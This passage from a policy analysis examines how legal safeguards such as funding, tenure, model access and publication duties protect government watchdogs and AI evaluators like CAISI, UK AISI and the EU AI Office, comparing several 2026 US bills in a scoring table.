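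Another dismissal followed on 11 February, when Paul Martin, the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development, was fired a day after reporting that the administration's freeze on foreign aid had left $489 million of food at risk of spoiling or going astray. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that he was fired because of the report.

Eight of the dismissed inspectors sued. On 24 September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the president had plainly broken the law by ignoring the notice requirement, but she did not reinstate them. If she had, Trump could have sent Congress the required notice and dismissed them again 30 days later. The violation seemed likely to cost the government at most about a month's pay per inspector. At salaries of around $200,000, that is less than $300,000 of taxpayers' money for all 17.

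The law could strengthen the notice rule by providing that a dismissal takes effect only after the 30 days, and that the official keeps full access and authority until then. An evaluator's director would then have a month to finish and publish urgent work. A president might disobey that rule too, but a court could order a useful remedy before the month ended.

The 2022 law worked better at controlling who replaces a dismissed inspector. The inspector's senior deputy normally becomes the acting replacement, and the president can otherwise choose only people from other inspectors' offices, so he could not immediately put a political aide in charge. The dismissed inspectors' offices kept their staff and went on producing reports, though a deputy who has just seen the boss dismissed may well be more careful.

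The next attack was on funding. The inspectors' joint council trains their staff, investigates complaints against inspectors and publishes their reports on Oversight.gov. Inspectors' offices pay for the council out of their own budgets, so it does not need a large appropriation, but the White House budget office must still release the money. When the new fiscal year began on 1 October 2025, the office refused, and a spokesperson accused inspectors general of being corrupt and partisan. The council sent its staff home, and Oversight.gov went offline along with the websites of more than a dozen inspectors.

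Grassley and Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, objected publicly, and the White House later released part of the money. Legislators from the president's party had more effect on the funding than on the dismissals. They were asking for a few million dollars for a council, which was probably easier to concede than reinstating 17 officials the president did not want. In both disputes the executive did the damage through its control over appointments and payments, and Congress failed to defend rules it had written.

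### Which safeguards survive a determined majority?

A majority that controls the legislature and the executive can defeat every statutory safeguard described here by passing a new law. It can shorten terms, lower a levy, repeal a duty to publish and close overlapping evaluators. Constitutional status is harder to remove, but a majority large enough to amend the constitution can remove it. The safeguards differ in how much time, publicity and agreement it takes to defeat them.

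Attackers will usually choose the cheapest method that works. If the possible methods would cost them c₁, c₂ and so on, the evaluator's protection is only as strong as

C = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ).

Suppose that, on an invented scale of political trouble for the government, repeal scores 9, dismissing the director scores 6 and freezing the budget scores 2. Doubling the score for dismissal would leave the evaluator no safer, because the government would freeze the budget anyway. Adding a funding formula that raises the score for a freeze to 5 would more than double the evaluator's protection. The IDI survey suggests that many countries have strengthened safeguards such as protection from dismissal but neglected protection of the budget.

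Standing funding, staggered terms and a specific duty to publish make interference hardest, because opponents must pass a law in public or wait several years. These safeguards work even if nobody in the legislature is paying attention. A budget sent directly to the legislature and a right of access help against ministers but do little against a hostile majority. For-cause protection from dismissal depends on the courts, and American courts have largely withdrawn it. A requirement to give notice of dismissal, without an effective remedy, failed against a president who could act without a vote in Congress.

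Unlike the other safeguards, overlapping evaluators and prompt publication can limit the damage even after an attack succeeds. A legislature that closes an evaluator can't easily make people forget a report they have already read. The evaluator should keep copies of its reports outside government, since the inspectors' reports were much harder to find once the budget office stopped paying for their website.

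## How well would current AI laws and bills protect an evaluator?

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish CAISI in statute for the first time, but it contains few of the safeguards that have helped other watchdogs. The latest published text is the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June. It requires the Commerce Secretary to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST within 60 days of the bill becoming law. After that, a Secretary could no longer lawfully close or rename the centre on their own authority.

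### What H.R. 9363 would protect

The Secretary would appoint the director, who must have suitable experience. The bill sets no term and does not restrict dismissal. A rule allowing dismissal only for cause might not survive in court after *Trump v. Slaughter*, but the bill also doesn't require advance notice of dismissal with reasons, which Congress requires for inspectors general.

Developers would still decide whether to give the centre access to their unreleased models, because the bill provides only for voluntary agreements. The centre would not need an agreement to test models already on sale. Its mandate is broad, since the director may evaluate "any relevant artificial intelligence system".

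The bill lets the director, rather than the Secretary or the White House, decide whether to publish reports, but a director who can be dismissed at any time would find it hard to publish against their wishes. Linos and Pegram found that flexible wording achieved little in authoritarian states, and this clause could have the same weakness. Reports would also go through NIST's internal review, which could protect scientists from political editing or give officials another chance to stop a report.

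The confidentiality clause may matter more. The centre could not publish information from a developer without the developer's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the developer. This is sensible because companies share more when regulators can't use the material against them. But the bill is unclear about whether "information" includes the results of tests on a model that the developer lent to the centre. If it does, a developer could block the centre from publishing bad results for its own model.

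The Secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary, which would help the centre compete with AI companies for staff. The cap applies to appointments "under this subsection", and that subsection also covers hiring ordinary staff. Congress presumably means to cap only the specially paid experts, but a hostile Secretary could read the provision as limiting the whole centre to 15 people.

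The bill authorises $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, but the centre's legal basis would end five years after the bill became law. If the president signed it in December 2026, that basis would end in December 2031, about nine months before the authorised funding does. A Commerce Secretary might then keep the centre running without a statute, as it runs now, though opponents could argue that Congress had meant it to close.

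Another clause would give the centre more influence. Its director would take part in every interagency White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

If the bill had been law in 2026, the White House could still have removed Collin Burns after four days, and the Commerce Department could still have deleted the web page about testing agreements. But the centre's head would have had a right to join any formal discussions between agencies about Mythos. The publication halt would have conflicted with a statute that lets the director decide whether to publish, but a director without job protection would probably have obeyed it.

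### Why the bill authorises only $20 million

When the House science committee considered the bill in late June, its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, withdrew an amendment for $100 million a year. According to Roll Call, he said nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a larger sum but did not want the figure to endanger the bill later.

Transformer's two sources instead cited a House rule that stops bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million. They said the rule blocked the larger sum before anyone formally introduced it, which doesn't quite fit Roll Call's description of an amendment offered and withdrawn. Still, the ceiling explains the outcome better than uncertainty about costs does, because the bill authorises exactly $20 million.

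H.R. 9363 had not reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped to combine it with other bills for a vote in December. Vedomosti reported in late November that House Republicans wanted $100 million a year until 2029, which suggests that the combined version might be more generous than the committee's. H.R. 9363 was not law at the start of December, and it will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January.

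### The Great American AI Act

The $100 million figure comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a larger draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released in June. The draft would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. Money appropriated for the centre would remain available until spent, which would protect it from a pocket rescission.

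The draft would also let CAISI charge fees to large developers and licensed auditors, and spend the income without a yearly vote. No other American bill described here goes as far towards standing funding. But the director could choose not to charge the fees. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding has the same weakness, and it stopped working well when the bureau's own head didn't want the money. The centre's statute, including the fees, would expire after three years.

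CAISI would have to publish summaries of the licensed auditors' findings, but not its own test results. The director would have no fixed term.

The draft drew opposition because it would also have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two software industry associations among the draft's supporters and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, among the critics of that provision. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills.

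### Licensed auditors under the FRONTIER Act

The safety rules went into the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925 in the U.S. House of Representatives, which relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government licenses to audit AI developers. A developer would have to hire one if, over three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The organisation would judge whether the developer does enough to prevent catastrophes, which the bill defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Smaller developers that had spent at least $1 billion would need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own published safety plan.

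The bill is strong on access and publication. Developers would have to open their records, systems and staff to the licensed organisation or risk fines of up to $1 million a day. The organisation would report at least every six months to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a copy, with reasons for any redactions. State attorneys general could also ask to receive reports and sue developers that broke the rules. This overlap is useful because federal officials can't dismiss a state attorney general.

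The weak point is the official who would run the system, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the position's only basis is a single line in the bill's definitions. The bill authorises no money for the office and gives it no special hiring powers. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, so the Senate couldn't keep the position vacant, but the Secretary could appoint anyone.

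An unsympathetic Under Secretary could greatly weaken oversight without any new law. Developers would have a year to hire a verification organisation, starting when the Under Secretary licenses the first one able to take on the work. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives sets a deadline for writing the licensing rules but none for granting that first licence. If no organisation received one, the requirement to hire a verifier would never take effect. The Under Secretary could also raise, but not lower, the thresholds for revenue, spending and computing power. Courts could check whether the raised thresholds still covered the developers that pose catastrophic risks, but a lawsuit would take time.

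King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it doesn't write today's technical standards into law. King expects competition to improve the auditors, since no developer wants an auditor with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model, also favours competing organisations that can lose their licences.

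The Gujarat experiment gives a reason to doubt this, because auditors there competed for clients and reported false readings. Suppose five organisations would report 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of every ten serious weaknesses they find. If a public office assigned auditors by lot, they would report 7 on average, but a developer free to choose could pick the one that reports 5. Losing a licence is a real penalty, but the government may not notice a lenient audit until something goes wrong. The bill also protects licensed organisations from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, with an exception for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Random assignment would fit easily into the rest of the bill. As the bill is written, the main check on the auditors' independence besides the licensing rules would be a yearly GAO report.

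LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors and override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

### Where should CAISI sit?

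The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI. King sees no problem in that, and wants Congress to fund a strong testing centre while other officials handle licences and enforcement. The Commons committee's plan for Britain divides the work similarly.

The two American bills could conflict. H.R. 9363 would bar the government from using what a developer gives CAISI to regulate that developer. Suppose CAISI tested an unreleased model and found that it could help someone attack a power grid. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the model, but the developer could argue that the Secretary may not rely on CAISI's test. Congress could prevent this with an exception for emergencies.

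Some lawmakers want to move CAISI out of the Commerce Department. Transformer reports discussions about the departments of Energy, State and War, partly because Commerce's job of promoting growth can conflict with safety. The Energy Department has national security expertise and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputers. But the War Department uses AI models itself, so moving CAISI there could replace one conflict of interest with another. Both departments also do much of their work in secret, so a move to either could make CAISI's work less likely to be published. H.R. 9363 would allow, but not require, the Commerce Secretary to study moving CAISI within the department or creating a separate agency there.

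The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3952, would keep the centre in NIST. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced it in February. The centre's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI. It could still assess AI systems, but only with public information or what developers chose to provide. That mission is close to the focus on standards that Michael Kratsios recommended in January, and a director could legally favour writing guidelines over testing models.

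The American AI Security Act goes furthest on access. It would make reviews by the National Security Agency compulsory and require developers to hand over information about training and safety tests. MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules. A hostile Commerce Secretary could therefore affect how well the reviews worked, even though another department's agency would carry them out.

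### State laws

California and New York regulate developers of the most capable models, but neither has a state body comparable to CAISI. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which doesn't test models. The attorney general can seek fines.

New York's RAISE Act comes closer, providing for an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will assess large developers and publish yearly reports. Unlike CAISI, the office will have a legal basis and a duty to publish. But it will work mainly from what developers disclose, and the governor chooses the department's head with the state senate's consent.

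The FRONTIER Act could stop states from setting up anything stronger, because it would bar them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas that include outside audits and access to models for testing. Under the Act, New York could still hire testers, but it could not require a developer to give them access to an unreleased model.

The effect on laws already in force is less clear. King describes the bill as overriding "new" state laws, which suggests that existing ones would survive. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the clause as aimed at the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Unlike the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act, this clause has no end date. If a later Congress repealed the federal audits but left the clause in place, no government in the country could require an audit.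 Trahan's planned revision would avoid most of this danger by letting states set stricter rules.

### Britain and the European Union

The British government has still not introduced a bill to put UK AISI on a statutory footing, although ministers once promised one. The Commons committee's proposals concentrate on access to models and the new regulator's powers. They would help UK AISI in its dealings with developers, but ministers could still change its budget, director or publication policy. A British statute could address this fairly simply by requiring the institute to publish a short result for every model it tests.

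The EU's AI Office is much better placed to obtain models. It is part of the European Commission, which has had the power under the AI Act to evaluate general-purpose AI models since August 2026. The Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses.

The European Parliament would find it hard to abolish the AI Office. In general only the Commission can propose EU laws, and a change to the AI Act would also need national governments' approval. Parliament can force out the whole Commission with a two-thirds majority, but it can't dismiss the head of the AI Office.

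The AI Office has little protection from the European Commission itself, which can reassign its staff. The Commission also promotes Europe's AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States, so if a finding about an American model came at an awkward moment in trade talks, the Commission would have to weigh the finding against the talks. The AI Act does not require the Commission to publish the results of its evaluations.

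National authorities have stronger protection on paper. Under the Act they must work "independently, impartially and without bias", and governments must give them adequate money and staff. This wording is weaker than the "complete independence" that EU law required in the Hungarian case, but an official dismissed early could at least cite it. But the Commission, not the national authorities, supervises general-purpose models, so EU law explicitly promises independence to the bodies with less responsibility for the most dangerous models.

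### Private evaluators under the White House accord

The White House accord, which President Trump asked AI companies to join in September 2026, is a voluntary safety pact, not a law. Congress does not fund the private firms that test these companies' models, so it can't defund them, and no minister can dismiss their directors.

Developers have the corresponding power instead, because they can shorten a test, withhold the version of a model without safeguards, or hire another evaluator next time. Under a voluntary accord, the evaluator cannot object in court unless its contract gives it that right. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers could still change auditors but could not go without one, and the auditor would have to describe any important limit on its access in its report. These requirements would matter most to an evaluator that had just reported unfavourable findings, because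 a client that replaced it would still have to explain itself to the next auditor.

### The bills and laws compared

The table scores the law, not what happens in practice. A 0 means no legal protection, a 1 means protection that officials or developers can easily get round, and a 2 means protection that is hard to remove without a new law. A dash means no score.

| Body | Funding | Head's tenure | Access to models | Publication | Duration |
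|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI today | 0: yearly vote | 0: no protection | 0: voluntary | 0: officials decide | 0: no statute |
| Centre under H.R. 9363 | 1: $20 million authorised | 0: no term | 0: voluntary | 1: director may publish | 1: five years |
| Centre under the Great American AI Act | 2: fees, and $100 million authorised | 0: no term | 1: voluntary tests, compulsory audit reports | 1: summaries of audits | 1: three years |
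| Centre under S. 3952 | – | – | 0: voluntary | – | – |
| NSA under the American AI Security Act | – | – | 2: compulsory before release | – | – |
| Under Secretary under the FRONTIER Act | 0: fees for the developer register only | 0: no term | 1: audit reports, not models | 1: yearly incident summary | 2: no end date |
| Verification organisations under the FRONTIER Act | 1: developers must hire one but choose which | 1: licence, revocable for listed reasons | 2: compulsory, with fines | 2: redacted report within 30 days | 2: no end date |
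| New York's office | 1: part of a department that usually charges industry | 0: governor chooses department head | 0: documents, not models | 1: yearly report | 2: no end date |
| UK AISI | 0: ministers decide | 0: no protection | 0: voluntary | 0: ministers decide | 0: no statute |
| EU AI Office | 1: Commission's budget | 0: Commission can reassign | 2: compulsory, with fines | 0: no duty | 2: no end date |
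| Private evaluators under the accord | 0: clients or donors | 2: politicians can't dismiss | 0: voluntary | 1: contract may forbid | 0: client can leave |

Adding up the scores would be misleading, because opponents can attack a body at its weakest point. Of the bodies with a score in every column, only the FRONTIER Act's verification organisations have no zeros, and even they would need licences from an Under Secretary who scores zero in two columns.

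### Is a weak statute better than none?

Supporters of H.R. 9363 mostly argue for continuity. Obernolte told a hearing in January that it was unhealthy for each administration to start a new agency, MeriTalk reported. Transformer adds that a more stable centre might attract better staff. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, expects CAISI to do much the same work under the bill as it does now, but a little better.

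Amending a weak statute is also easier than passing a new one. Once the centre exists in law, a later Congress could use a few words in a larger bill to change "may" to "shall" in the publication clause or to delete the end date. To repeal the statute before that date, opponents would need to pass a new law, which a fairly small group of senators could block. The statute would also give the centre a legal basis for sharing information and staff with UK AISI.

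However, Congress might pass the bill, consider the matter settled and not return to it until the statute was about to expire. Developers could then use the deadline to ask for concessions. The consent rule would also write into law a limit that CAISI can now negotiate with each developer. The Office of Technology Assessment's statute, which is still in force, shows how little a law may achieve without money.

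On balance, the supporters have the better argument, provided that the bill isn't combined with other measures. CAISI has almost no legal protection to lose, and waiting for a stronger bill is risky. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, four short of the number usually needed to end debate, and President Trump would still have to sign the bill. But the December package could also limit state laws. If it combined a five-year statute for CAISI with a permanent ban on state audit requirements, supporters of independent testing would do better to oppose it and try again in January.
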